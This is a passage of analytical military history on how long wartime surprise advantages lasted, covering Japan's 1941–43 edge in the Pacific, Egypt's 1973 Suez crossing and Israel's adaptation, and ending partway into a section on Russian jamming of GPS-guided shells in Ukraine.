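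The decline before then was uneven. In 1941 the Germans advanced up to 1,000 km along the whole front. In 1942 they attacked only in the south but still covered more than 500 km to Stalingrad, and in 1943 they advanced about 30 km. Glantz stresses that the first two campaigns gave little sign of the 1943 failure, since every earlier summer offensive had at least begun with striking success.

By the official Russian count, more than six million Soviet soldiers were killed or captured or went missing in 1941 and 1942. Blitzkrieg's great encirclements account for a large share of these losses. The Soviet Union survived two years of them while it learned to counter blitzkrieg, but France had only six weeks, and lost much of its best equipment in the first three.

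By the battle of Kursk, the Soviets had learned how to stop a German breakthrough, but not yet how to do so without losing more men than the attacker. Official Russian figures put Soviet casualties in the defensive phase at about 178,000, roughly three times the German losses in the same fighting.

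## How long did Japan's advantage of December 1941 last?

Japan began its war against the United States and Britain with several advantages at once, whereas Germany relied on much the same method of attack for four years. Japan had secret plans, the world's strongest carrier force, an outstanding fighter aircraft, and a torpedo whose range American officers thought impossible. The Allies found counters to most of these within six months, but the torpedo was still surprising American admirals after sixteen months.

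### What was new at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii, to keep it from interfering with the conquest of South-East Asia. Navies had usually operated their carriers singly or in pairs. Japan put all six of its first-line carriers, with more than 420 aircraft, into one fleet. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Japanese Forces in the Pearl Harbor Attack* describes it as by far the most powerful carrier force assembled up to then. The fleet left northern Japan on 26 November and crossed more than 5,000 km of ocean in radio silence.

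The torpedoes were also new. An ordinary torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunged more than 30 m before it levelled out, and Pearl Harbor was only about 14 m deep on average. According to the National Park Service's *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, the Japanese solved this by adding wooden fins, changing the arming devices so that the torpedo could explode after a short run, and training their crews in simulated conditions.

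American officers had foreseen parts of this. American carriers staged mock attacks on Pearl Harbor in at least four major exercises in the 1920s and 1930s and achieved surprise, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. In November 1940 British torpedo aircraft sank or crippled three Italian battleships in Taranto harbour. In June 1941 the Navy Department warned Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, that torpedo attacks could succeed in less than 23 m of water, though the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum points out that nobody knew what this meant for a harbour as shallow as his. The Americans' main mistakes were about whether and when the attack would come. They had warnings, but, as the historian Roberta Wohlstetter later argued, these were hard to tell from misleading ones. Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, reviewed the plan for defending ships in port against aircraft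 and left it unchanged because he thought it as good as the equipment allowed.

The raid killed about 2,400 Americans and destroyed nearly 190 aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fit to Fight* (2014) counts 19 ships sunk or damaged, including all eight battleships in port. Japan lost 29 aircraft and five midget submarines. But the American carriers were away, and the attackers left the fuel tanks, the submarine base and most of the repair yard intact. The yard had 10 of the 19 ships back in the fleet by mid-1942. The battleship West Virginia took until September 1944, and only the battleships Arizona and Oklahoma and the old target ship Utah never returned.

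### The offensive to April 1942

Within hours of Pearl Harbor, Japanese forces also attacked the Philippines, Guam, Wake Island, Malaya, Singapore and Hong Kong. American commanders in the Philippines had known for about nine hours that the war had begun, yet Japanese aircraft caught their planes on the ground and destroyed about half of their heavy bombers. The last large American and Filipino force, on the Bataan peninsula, surrendered on 9 April, and the island fortress of Corregidor followed in May.

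The British sent the battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse from Singapore, without fighter cover, to attack the landings in Malaya. On 10 December land-based Japanese aircraft sank both, killing about 840 men and losing only a handful of planes. Aircraft alone had never before sunk a capital ship under way on the open sea. On 15 February Singapore surrendered with about 80,000 troops to a smaller Japanese army. In the Java Sea on 27 February, an Allied squadron trying to stop the invasion of Java lost two cruisers, three destroyers and about 2,300 men without sinking a Japanese warship. Java surrendered in early March.

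In April 1942, five of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor raided Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. British codebreakers had given warning, and most of the ships had left harbour. Japanese aircraft found several of them at sea anyway and sank the carrier Hermes, two heavy cruisers and some smaller ships, while losing about 20 planes. By then Japan's advantage was largely ordinary military strength, which a warning could not remove. Japan had taken almost everything it set out to take and had not lost a warship larger than a destroyer. It kept these gains long after the surprise had worn off. The Americans did not return to the Philippines until October 1944, and the British got Singapore back only when Japan surrendered.

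### The secrecy of Japanese plans

By the spring of 1942 Allied codebreakers could read parts of the main Japanese naval code. In April they learned that Japan was about to land troops at Port Moresby in New Guinea, and Nimitz sent two carriers to meet them. In the Battle of the Coral Sea, from 4 to 8 May, Japan lost the light carrier Shoho, and the Americans lost the large carrier Lexington, a destroyer and an oiler. The Americans lost more tonnage, but the Japanese called off the landing. One of Japan's large carriers was damaged and another lost many of its aircraft, so both missed the next operation.

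In that operation Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto meant to seize Midway, an atoll about 2,000 km northwest of Hawaii, and destroy the American carriers when they came to rescue it. The Americans learned the approximate date and strength of the attack from decoded messages, but these identified the target only as "AF". To check that AF was Midway, the garrison there reported by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that AF was short of fresh water. Nimitz placed three carriers northeast of the atoll earlier than the Japanese thought possible. John Thach, who led a fighter squadron on one of them, recalled in an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute that the pilots were fairly optimistic the night before the battle because they expected to achieve tactical surprise themselves.

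On 4 June American dive bombers fatally damaged all four Japanese carriers, each of which had attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan also lost a heavy cruiser, about 250 aircraft and about 3,000 men. The Americans lost the carrier Yorktown, a destroyer, about 150 aircraft and just over 300 men. They also needed luck to win. Zeros and anti-aircraft guns destroyed nearly every American torpedo bomber before the dive bombers arrived, and one group of dive bombers found the carriers only by following a stray Japanese destroyer. But without the decoded messages, the American carriers would probably have been in port or on their way to the wrong place.

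Japan's plans had therefore stayed secret for about five months. Japan regained some secrecy by changing its codes and call signs before and after Midway, apparently as a routine precaution. In August 1942 American radio operators intercepted the Japanese plan for a night attack off Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, but the codebreakers needed a couple of weeks to read it. By then, as Cox (2017) recounts in *H-009-1*, the Allies had lost four heavy cruisers in the attack. In late November the Americans again had warning from radio intelligence, this time of a Japanese supply run to Guadalcanal, but the information on the number and type of ships was wrong.

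### The Zero

The Mitsubishi Zero, Japan's main naval fighter, could out-turn and out-climb the Wildcat, its American counterpart. The Americans had little excuse for being surprised by it, because Japan had flown it in China since September 1940 and a US Navy intelligence bulletin described its performance in September 1941. Thach read the description and spent his evenings working out a defence with matchsticks on a table, then tested it in the air.

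The result was the Thach weave. Two fighters, or two pairs, fly side by side some distance apart. When a Zero gets behind one of them, they turn sharply towards each other. The Zero must then either break off or follow its target into the other fighter's line of fire.

Thach first used the weave in combat at Midway, where his six Wildcats faced far more Zeros and only one Wildcat was lost. The Zeros still shot down all but two of the torpedo bombers he was escorting, according to The National Interest's *How Japan's Zero Aircraft Surprised Its Enemies*. After the battle, Thach rewrote the section on fighter tactics in the fleet's carrier doctrine, replacing three-plane divisions with divisions of two pairs, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Other squadrons took up the weave, and the Japanese ace Saburo Sakai later described how it frustrated one of his squadron mates over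 Guadalcanal.

On the day of Thach's first test in combat, a Zero made a forced landing in a bog on Akutan, in the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, and flipped over, killing its pilot. An American patrol found the plane almost undamaged about five weeks later, and a navy pilot began test flights in September. He found that its controls stiffened at high speed, especially in a roll to the right, and that its engine cut out when he pushed the nose down sharply. An American with a Zero behind him could therefore escape by diving and rolling right.

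Masatake Okumiya, a Japanese officer and historian, considered the loss of this Zero no less serious than the defeat at Midway. The American historian John Lundstrom disputes that the Americans needed it to work out how to beat the Zero. The dates support Lundstrom at least on the weave, which Thach had used in battle three months before the first test flight. The captured aircraft did not inspire the Hellcat, which eventually replaced the Wildcat, because the first Hellcat flew in June 1942, before anyone had found the wreck. Testing the Zero more likely helped by allowing the Americans to give all their pilots the same reliable advice.

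Neither the weave nor the tests ended the Zero's advantage. According to Cox, when Japanese aircraft attacked the landings at Guadalcanal on 7 and 8 August 1942, they shot down about half of the American navy fighters that opposed them. The Japanese bombers also suffered heavy losses. The balance changed decisively in 1943, when the Americans brought in the much faster Corsair and Hellcat. On 30 June 1943 American fighters nearly wiped out a sweep of 27 Zeros over the central Solomons. On 11 November more than 100 Japanese aircraft attacked three American carriers near Rabaul, the main Japanese base in the region. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-024-1* puts Japanese losses at about 35 aircraft. The Americans lost 14, and none of their ships were hit. The Hellcat and new anti-aircraft shells, which exploded when they came near an aircraft, both contributed to this result.

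### Night fighting and the Type 93 torpedo

Japanese admirals had long expected to be outnumbered by the American fleet, and planned to wear it down with torpedo attacks at night. The navy trained hard for this in realistic conditions, chose lookouts with exceptional night vision, and spent more than ten years developing the Type 93 torpedo, which burned its fuel with pure oxygen instead of air and so left hardly any bubbles on the surface. According to *H-008-3* (Cox, 2017), it could travel about 40 km at 35 knots, or 22 km at 50 knots, with a warhead of nearly 500 kg. Japanese ships typically fired it from 11 to 20 km away, while American ships fired their torpedoes from within about 9 km.

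In 1940 an informant in Tokyo described the Type 93 torpedo to the American naval attaché. The navy's weapons bureau dismissed the report, believing Japan could not have built a better torpedo than America's. The Allies first faced the Type 93 in the Java Sea in February 1942, when it sank two Dutch cruisers. But survivors of such attacks tended to blame a submarine, because they had seen no enemy ship that seemed close enough to fire a torpedo. The Type 93 therefore stayed secret through repeated use in battle, which is unusual for a weapon.

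In the early hours of 9 August 1942, a Japanese force of seven cruisers and a destroyer attacked two groups of Allied cruisers off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal. It launched its torpedoes, lit up its targets with flares, then opened fire with its guns, sinking four heavy cruisers. The Allies lost 1,023 dead, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Savo Island*. Japan lost about 60 men and no ships in the battle, though an American submarine sank one of the cruisers on its way home. Savo is better evidence of Japanese skill at night fighting than of the torpedo's range, because shellfire did much of the damage. At least 65 shells hit Astoria and at least 85 hit Vincennes. The Allied crews were also exhausted after almost 48 hours at their highest state of alert.

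The Battle of Tassafaronga on 30 November is a clearer test of the torpedo. Five American cruisers and six destroyers met eight Japanese destroyers, six of them loaded with supplies for Guadalcanal. The Americans detected the enemy by radar at about 21 km, six minutes before Japanese lookouts saw them. The American admiral hesitated for several minutes before giving his leading destroyer permission to fire torpedoes, and all the torpedoes missed. His five cruisers concentrated their guns on the nearest Japanese ship and sank it. The other Japanese destroyers, guided by the American gun flashes, fired 44 torpedoes in about ten minutes (Cox, 2017, *H-013-1*). They sank one heavy cruiser and crippled three more, none of which fought again for at least eight months. Still, none of the supplies reached the Japanese troops on Guadalcanal.

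The Americans learned slowly, in part because they kept losing the ships that had experience. None of the cruisers at Tassafaronga had fought a surface battle at night, because the enemy had sunk or disabled all those that had. The Americans could also draw the wrong lesson from a victory. In March 1943 American cruisers surprised two Japanese destroyers near the island of Kolombangara and sank both before the second could fire its torpedoes. The cruisers had again all fired at the leading ship first, but this time it did them no harm.

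Rear Admiral Walden Ainsworth used the same tactics in two battles in July 1943. He planned to overwhelm the Japanese with radar-directed gunfire before they could launch torpedoes, but he opened fire from 6 to 9 km away, well within torpedo range. He did not know that Japanese destroyers could reload their torpedo tubes at sea. At Kolombangara they reloaded in 18 minutes and came back to hit two more cruisers and a destroyer. The Japanese also used a new device that detected American radar to track his ships for almost two hours before he found them. Ainsworth claimed to have sunk at least twelve ships in the two battles, and if he believed this, he had little reason to change his tactics. Cox (2018) writes in *H-020-2* that the true number was three.

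### The victory at Vella Gulf

Commander Arleigh Burke reached the South Pacific in February 1943 and studied the defeat at Tassafaronga. Before the war, the US Navy had told its destroyers to open fire with guns and save their torpedoes for large ships, which gave the Japanese gun flashes to aim at. Burke proposed dividing the destroyers into two groups. The first would approach silently using radar, launch torpedoes and turn away, while the second would hold its fire until the torpedoes hit.

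Burke moved to another post before he could try this, but Commander Frederick Moosbrugger adopted the plan almost unchanged. On the night of 6 August 1943 he took six destroyers into Vella Gulf, west of Kolombangara, to intercept four Japanese destroyers carrying troops and supplies. The Japanese had used this route successfully at least twice in the previous few weeks, and one of their captains, Tameichi Hara, had privately feared an ambush. Moosbrugger's leading group fired 24 torpedoes and turned away. The torpedoes sank or crippled three of the four ships within minutes, and gunfire sank the crippled ones. Over 1,500 Japanese died, most of them soldiers being transported. The Americans had two minor injuries, neither caused by the enemy.

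By then the Americans had captured an intact Type 93 and understood that Japan had the better torpedo. They had also begun to fix their own, which ran too deep and often failed to explode. Moosbrugger's crews disconnected the unreliable magnetic exploders. On the destroyer Maury, Lieutenant Russell Crenshaw also set all the torpedoes to run as shallow as possible, contrary to official guidelines. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he later reckoned that his ship had scored five of the first seven hits. Moosbrugger's official report gave much of the credit to radar, but the Americans had the same type of radar when they lost at Tassafaronga, and since then they had changed the order in which they used their weapons.

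The table gives the losses in seven of the night battles. Most of the figures are from Cox and the Naval History and Heritage Command.

| Battle | Allied ships sunk | Allied dead | Japanese ships sunk | Japanese dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savo Island, August 1942 | 4 heavy cruisers | 1,023 | None | About 60 |
| Tassafaronga, November 1942 | 1 heavy cruiser | 395 | 1 destroyer | 211 |
| Kula Gulf, July 1943 | 1 light cruiser | 168 | 2 destroyers | About 300 |
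| Kolombangara, July 1943 | 1 destroyer | 89 | 1 light cruiser | About 480 |
| Vella Gulf, August 1943 | None | 0 | 3 destroyers | Over 1,500 |
| Empress Augusta Bay, November 1943 | None | 18 | 1 light cruiser, 1 destroyer | At least 430 |
| Cape St George, November 1943 | None | 0 | 3 destroyers | 647 |

The number of ships sunk understates the Japanese advantage at Tassafaronga and Kolombangara, because Japanese torpedoes also damaged three cruisers in each battle. The Japanese kept some of this advantage after Vella Gulf. In October 1943, off the island of Vella Lavella, their destroyers sank one American destroyer, badly damaged two others and lost one of their own. But at Empress Augusta Bay, Japanese ships with a total of 88 torpedo tubes scored only one hit, on a ship they had not aimed at. The American cruisers there opened fire from about 17 km and turned away when they expected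 torpedoes. At Cape St George, Burke fought five Japanese destroyers with five of his own. He launched torpedoes from about 5 km before the Japanese had seen him, and later changed course on a hunch just before a Japanese salvo exploded in his wake.

### How long each advantage lasted

The next table counts the months from the first use of each advantage against the Allies to the first counter that clearly worked.

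| Advantage | First use | First effective counter | Months | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret plans | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Codebreaking before the Coral Sea, May 1942 | 5 | New codes restored some secrecy that summer |
| Massed carriers | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Ambush at Midway, June 1942 | 6 | Japan had lost four of the original six |
| Zero fighter | December 1941 | Thach weave at Midway, June 1942 | 6 | Still the better fighter until 1943 |
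| Night attack with the Type 93 | Java Sea, February 1942 | Burke's tactics at Vella Gulf, August 1943 | 17 | One more Japanese victory, in October 1943 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Americans had won night battles in October and November 1942, but mainly with guns, and they learned nothing about the torpedo. If those victories count as an effective counter, the last figure would be about eight months. The Zero's six months would be 21 if counted from its first use in China. The Zero also kept some advantage for at least a year after the first counter, so six months underestimates how long adaptation took.

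The quick counters also had a head start. American codebreakers had been working on the Japanese naval code since before the war, and Thach began developing his weave before he had seen a Zero. The navy also had early information about the Type 93 torpedo, but rejected it, then misread the evidence from its own sinking ships. The difference between the fast cases and the slow one was whether somebody believed the first reports and acted on them.

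### Learning and American production

Japan would have lost its lead even if the Americans had learned nothing. The US Navy ordered 11 large Essex-class carriers in 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, and had 17 of the class in commission by the end of the war. Japan completed a handful of large carriers in the same period. Yamamoto warned his prime minister in 1940 that in a war he could run wild for six months or a year, but had no confidence in what would follow.

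Codebreaking, good decisions and luck stopped the Japanese offensive before American industry could. The first Essex-class carriers did not go into action until the second half of 1943, too late to explain Japan's earlier setbacks. At Midway, three American carriers faced four Japanese ones, all built or begun before the war. By the end of September 1942, Japanese submarines had put one American carrier out of action and sunk another, leaving two in the Pacific, about as many as the large carriers Japan still had fit for battle. By the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison's count, each side lost 24 warships in the six-month struggle for Guadalcanal.

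The effects of learning are harder to separate from those of production in the air war, because the Americans finally beat the Zero with new aircraft and Japan was also running out of experienced pilots. Vella Gulf is cleaner evidence of learning, because all six of Moosbrugger's destroyers had entered service before Pearl Harbor. Their radar was new, but most of the difference from Tassafaronga was in their tactics and in what the crews knew about their torpedoes. Burke's victory at Cape St George is weaker evidence, since all his destroyers were new.

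Other American reinforcements mattered well before the new carriers arrived. During November 1942 the number of American aircraft on Guadalcanal rose from 85 to almost 190, giving the Americans control of the surrounding waters by day, so Japan had to supply its troops at night with fast destroyers that could carry only a little food. Japan won the naval battles of Savo Island and Tassafaronga, but its soldiers on Guadalcanal were starving. It withdrew the survivors in February 1943, six months before the Americans won at Vella Gulf.

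## Why did Egypt's surprise of 1973 fade within weeks?

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had taken the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967. By the next morning about 50,000 Egyptian troops had crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai. By 23 October Israeli tanks were on the Egyptian side of the canal and had cut off one of Egypt's two field armies. Israel had reversed the course of the war in less than three weeks, whereas the Soviet army had needed two years to stop a German armoured offensive near its starting line. Yet Egypt later regained all of Sinai, which its president had never expected to take by force.

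### A plan for the weaker side

President Anwar Sadat knew that Egypt could not defeat Israel outright. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Gawrych, 1996) describes his plan to win politically instead. Sadat told his generals that holding even ten centimetres of Sinai would change Egypt's position. He wanted to kill enough Israelis to shake the country's confidence that its army could deter any attack, and to push the United States into brokering a settlement. Many of his commanders preferred to wait until they could retake Sinai in one campaign, and he dismissed his war minister for resisting a limited war.

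Israel had won in 1967 with aircraft and tanks, so the Egyptians planned to counter both. Israeli pilots trained for about 200 flying hours a year and Egyptian pilots for about 70. Egypt therefore relied on Soviet surface-to-air missiles instead of its air force to contest control of the air. The missiles reached about 20 km into Sinai from the west bank of the canal, so the infantry would stop 12–15 km beyond the canal, where the missiles could still protect them.

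The first troops across would carry two weapons against tanks: the Sagger, a small missile that its operator steered through a wire with a joystick, and the RPG-7, a rocket launcher with a much shorter range. Israeli intelligence knew of the Sagger but had not expected so many. Since 1967 Israel had also converted infantry brigades to armour and counted on aircraft to do the work of artillery, so its tanks had little help against a man hiding behind a dune with a missile, and would have even less if the surface-to-air missiles kept the aircraft away.

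The Egyptians also had to get their own tanks over the canal, which was about 200 m wide. On the far bank the Israelis had built a sand wall 20–25 m high. To open one passage 7 m wide, engineers had to remove 1,500 cubic metres of sand, which took 60 men with explosives and a bulldozer five to six hours of uninterrupted work. In 1971 a young officer suggested washing the sand away with water pumps. Five pumps, two German and three British, could do the job in two hours. Israeli planners thought the Egyptians would need at least a day to breach the wall and establish a sizeable bridgehead. They had seen the pumps in Egyptian exercises but apparently missed their significance.

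### Hiding the attack

Israel's war plans relied on 48 hours' warning from military intelligence, enough time to mobilise the reserves and attack the missile sites. Intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not start a major war until it had an air force that could challenge Israel's, and that Syria would not fight alone. Their reasoning made sense if Egypt wanted to win a conventional campaign, but it was wrong because Sadat's aims were limited.

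In May 1973 unusual Arab military activity alarmed the Israeli government, which called up some reservists at great cost even though intelligence officers thought war very unlikely. No attack came. When the same officers gave the same reassurance in the autumn, few senior commanders questioned it. The false alarm in May had this effect whether or not Egypt meant it as a deception.

Egypt hid its final preparations inside its annual autumn exercise, which it had announced long in advance. Units moved up to the canal to train, then withdrew, leaving some men hidden behind Egypt's sand rampart. On 4 October the government announced it was demobilising 20,000 troops. Egyptian intelligence spread stories that Sadat was ill and looking for a house in Europe, and on the morning of the attack soldiers posed as fishermen along the canal. Even division commanders learned the date only on 3 October,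 and platoon commanders learned of the war six hours before it began.

The secret nearly got out. Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafiz al-Asad, warned the Soviet Union, which began to fly its officials' families home. The Israelis noticed, put their forces on the highest alert and sent more tanks to the Golan, but did not call up the reserves. Israel received a definite warning at about 4:30 on the morning of 6 October, but the source said the attack would start at 18:00. It started at 14:05, a compromise reached three days earlier between Egypt, which wanted to attack at dusk, and Syria, which wanted to attack at dawn. The Israeli commander in the south had ordered his tanks to take up their final positions at 16:00.

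### The crossing and the counterattack

Some 2,000 Egyptian guns opened fire, and at 14:20 the first 8,000 men set out in rubber boats. They climbed the sand wall, went round the Israeli strongpoints and set up ambushes about a kilometre inland. Only about 460 Israeli reservists held the strongpoints, with 291 tanks spread behind them. The pumps opened many passages through the wall within two to three hours, though clay slowed the work in the south. Egyptian staff studies had predicted 17,000 casualties in the crossing, but by the next morning Egypt had lost 280 dead.

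The Israeli tanks drove forward to support the strongpoints, as their plan required, but they went without reconnaissance and ran into waiting Egyptian infantry. By the end of the morning of 7 October, about 100 of the 291 tanks remained. Gawrych blames most of the early losses on the determination to relieve the trapped garrisons. Israeli commanders delayed ordering the garrisons to evacuate until the Egyptians had surrounded nearly all of them.

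On 8 October General Avraham Adan's reserve division counterattacked with 183 tanks, only four self-propelled guns and almost no air support. He meant to drive south along the canal, staying at least 3 km from the bank to avoid the antitank weapons. Because of changed orders and a navigation error, his brigades instead drove straight at the Egyptian positions. A battalion of about 25 tanks attacked in the morning and lost 18 within minutes. Another battalion of 25 attacked the same area in the afternoon and also lost 18. By nightfall Adan had about 100 tanks left. General Ariel Sharon's division lost around 50 more the next day in attacks that the chief of staff, David Elazar, had wanted to avoid.

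Israel was also losing aircraft quickly. Across both fronts, it had lost 30 by the afternoon of 7 October and 44 by the evening of 8 October, more than a tenth of its combat aircraft. The air force had planned to destroy the missile sites first. But it had no warning, and Syrian tanks were close to breaking through on the Golan, so it had to bomb ground troops while the missiles were still working. Surprise in timing thus kept Israel from using a countermeasure it had already prepared.

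### How the Israelis adapted

Israeli crews who survived Sagger attacks learned the missile's weakness. It took more than ten seconds to fly 1.5 km, and its operator had to watch both the missile and the target all the way. Crews began to post lookouts for the flash of a launch. When someone radioed a warning, the target swerved or backed behind a dune, while other tanks fired machine guns or shells at the launch point. Even a near miss could make the operator lose control of the missile. None of this needed new equipment, and men who had fought in the first days could teach it to arriving reservists in a few minutes.

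These tactics spread within days, largely from unit to unit. According to Marcus, Finkel's *On Flexibility* credits the initiative of individual units and an army culture that encouraged improvisation. The heavy losses of 8 and 9 October show that not everyone had learned the tactics yet, or that commanders gave their crews little chance to use them. Tanks also remained vulnerable after the tactics spread. On the night of 15 October, an Israeli brigade under Colonel Amnon Reshef attacked Egyptian positions near the canal with 97 tanks and had 41 left by four in the morning. Much of this fighting was at very close range, where the Sagger was of little use, but Egyptian infantry and tanks could still destroy many Israeli tanks.

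The air force recovered more slowly. It lost 30 aircraft in the first 27 hours of the war but only 14 in the next 27. Part of this decline came from caution rather than learning. Pilots dropped their bombs from safer distances and often missed, so the missiles blunted much of the attack even when they hit no aircraft. The air force had also shifted most of its effort to the Golan. Jamming equipment from the United States helped, but the missiles over the canal continued to restrict Israeli aircraft until Israeli tanks reached the launchers, about two weeks into the war.

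Israel's full response took years. After the war it bought more self-propelled artillery and modern armoured carriers so that guns and infantry could accompany its tanks, and it acquired drones and radar aircraft to deal with air defences. In June 1982 its air force destroyed most of Syria's missile batteries in Lebanon in one afternoon. Many of those batteries used the SAM-6, the mobile missile that had caused Israel so much trouble in 1973.

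### The attack of 14 October

After the success of 8 October, several Egyptian officers wanted to push on at once to the mountain passes 50–55 km east of the canal. They argued that stopping would let the Israelis choose when to attack. The new war minister, Ahmad Ismail, and his chief of staff, Saad al-Shazli, refused to go beyond the range of the missiles. The heaviest launchers took about nine hours to move, and Egypt could inflict losses while losing less itself if it stayed on the defensive.

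There was a case both for and against an early Egyptian advance to the Sinai passes. On 8 October Egypt had about 800 tanks east of the canal, and that night Israel had only about 400 in Sinai. By 15 October Israel had roughly 700. Egypt's odds on the ground were therefore better early in the week, but any advance to the passes would have exposed its troops to the Israeli air force for the last 30 km.

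By then Israel had pushed the Syrians back and was advancing towards Damascus. Asad begged for help, and Sadat gave way because he needed Arab money and goodwill. Shazli and both field army commanders objected but won only a day's delay. On the morning of 14 October, one mechanised and four armoured brigades attacked on four routes across open ground, with the sun in their eyes. By early afternoon they were retreating, leaving behind about 250 tanks, more than Egypt had lost in the previous eight days. One brigade that set out towards the Mitla Pass with 124 tanks lost 60 in less than eight hours.

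The attack failed partly because it took Egyptian troops away from their missile cover, as Shazli had feared. But most of the brigades did not advance far enough for this to fully explain the failure, and Israeli tanks did much of the damage. The Egyptians had also given up the advantage of defending, and their tanks charged at hidden Israelis just as Israeli tanks had charged at hidden Egyptian infantry a week earlier. Some of the Israelis had new American TOW antitank missiles, for which the army had started a crash course on 11 October, though their number is unknown.

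Israel could choose its ground on 14 October because it had mobilised its reserves and nearly finished fighting Syria. So learning only partly explains why Egypt lost its advantage. Even if no Israeli crew had worked out how to dodge a Sagger missile, Egypt would have faced a much stronger army in the second week than on the first afternoon.

### Israel crosses the canal

The Israelis had wanted to cross to the west bank of the Suez Canal from the start, and Egypt's defeat on 14 October gave them the chance. They chose Deversoir, at the north end of the Great Bitter Lake, where a gap of about 40 km separated the two Egyptian armies. In the early hours of 16 October, 600 paratroopers crossed, and 30 tanks followed on rafts.

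The operation nearly failed. Egyptian infantry held the roads to the crossing site, and for 37 hours no more tanks crossed. Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, suggested abandoning the attempt. About 300 Israelis died in Reshef's battle on the first night. But the Egyptian command underestimated the force on the west bank and sent units against it one at a time. On 20 October Shazli asked to bring four armoured brigades back across the canal. Sadat refused because he wanted to keep all the ground he had won, and his war minister feared that a withdrawal could start a panic like the one in 1967.

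Adan's division crossed on the night of 17 October and drove south, overrunning missile sites and opening a gap through which the air force could support it. The division still took five days to reach the city of Suez, at about 20 km a day, and failed to capture it. A first ceasefire on 22 October did not hold, and by the second, on 25 October, the Israelis had surrounded 30,000–40,000 men of Egypt's Third Army. The other Egyptian army kept its positions on both banks.

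### What makes an army recover quickly

Two of Finkel's four cases of successful recovery come from this war, one on the ground and one in the air. According to Marcus's summary, Finkel looks for flexibility in an army's doctrine, its organisation and weapons, and the way its commanders think and give orders, and for a way to pass on lessons. Strength in one of these areas can make up for weakness in another. An army with many kinds of weapon is more likely to have one that works against a new threat. Israel's tank-heavy army had little such variety, but its junior commanders could change their tactics without waiting for permission.

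Finkel's example of slow recovery is Britain's war against German armour. In North Africa, the Germans often drew British tanks onto a screen of hidden antitank guns, including the powerful 88 mm. The British suffered heavy tank losses this way in June 1941 and were still charging such guns a year later. Many crews blamed better German tanks for losses that the guns had caused, and the British seldom used their own heavy anti-aircraft gun against tanks. British commanders first kept their tanks firmly in position and let the Germans attack at Alam Halfa, at the end of August 1942. The Israelis also charged antitank defences on 8 October 1973, but they were fighting from prepared positions within a week.

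Flexibility was probably less decisive than the comparison suggests. Israel paused its attacks in Sinai largely because it could not sustain two offensives at once, and Egypt then chose to attack. Finkel also directed the Israeli ground forces' doctrine department, so he was judging his own army. Gawrych is less flattering, writing that senior commanders kept trying to repeat the victory of 1967 and changed course only after severe losses. Both accounts could be right if crews and battalions learned faster than generals did. The crews could see the missiles coming, whereas the southern command reported for much of 8 October that the Egyptian army was about to collapse.

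### What Egypt gained

At the ceasefire Egypt still held most of the strip it had taken along the east bank, but one of its armies was cut off and Israeli troops were within about 100 km of Cairo. The surprise had failed when judged by territory or the balance of forces, but it had largely achieved what Sadat's orders called for. The war had killed more than 2,800 Israelis, in a country of just over three million. An official inquiry condemned the intelligence service and the high command, and Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned in April 1974. The United States began the mediation that Sadat had wanted. Egypt and Israel reached the Camp David accords in 1978 and signed a peace treaty in 1979, under which Israel gave back Sinai.

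The scholar Ofer Israeli argues that the war led directly to Camp David. The failure of the agreement Sadat offered Israel in 1971, which involved a withdrawal from the canal, supports this argument. But more than four years of diplomacy, including Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, lay between the war and the treaty, and American pressure and money helped to close the deal. Syria shared in the same surprise and also inflicted heavy losses, but it recovered only a small strip of the Golan. Surprise alone therefore cannot explain Egypt's success. Sadat was also willing to make peace, and Israel wanted an agreement that would take the largest Arab army out of any future war.

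Egypt's limited aims suited the short-lived advantage that surprise gave it. Its army needed only a few days to seize the far bank of the Suez Canal, and Israel then had to attack if it wanted the ground back. Sadat did worst when he abandoned those limited aims on 14 October. He could not have known that the superpowers would impose a ceasefire before the Third Army ran out of food and water. If they had waited another week or two, he might have entered the negotiations with much less to offer.

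## How fast do new weapons lose their effect in the Russia–Ukraine war?

Israeli tank crews learned to dodge Egypt's guided missiles within days, but it is hard to say how far the missiles' hit rate fell. The war that began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 offers better evidence. Both sides have fielded many new weapons, and figures exist for a few of them from before and after the enemy adapted. Some lost most of their effect within months. But most of the figures come from one of the warring sides, and one before-and-after pair has no clear source.

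### Shells, bombs and rockets guided by satellite

Excalibur is an American artillery shell with a range of about 40 km that steers itself to coordinates the crew enters before firing. In flight, the shell estimates its position with motion sensors and corrects the estimate with signals from GPS satellites. These signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a Russian transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or send the shell false ones (spoofing).

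The share of Ukraine's Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to a confidential Ukrainian study of nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The study attributed the fall to Russian jamming. The Washington Post first reported on the Ukrainian assessments in May 2024, describing a fall from over 50% to under 10%, and The New York Times gave the exact percentages a day later. According to Kyiv Post, a source described the study to the Times without showing it. Both accounts therefore come from the Ukrainian military, which was sharing its findings with Washington in the hope of getting better weapons.

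The August figure is less reliable than the January one, because by then crews were firing far fewer Excaliburs and observers did not see where many of them landed. The reported cost of a successful strike also rose only about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million. If each shell cost the same, a fall in the hit rate from 55% to 6% should have raised it ninefold. Perhaps the study counted hits and successful strikes differently. But even if the true August rate was three times the reported one, the hit rate fell by two-thirds in seven months.

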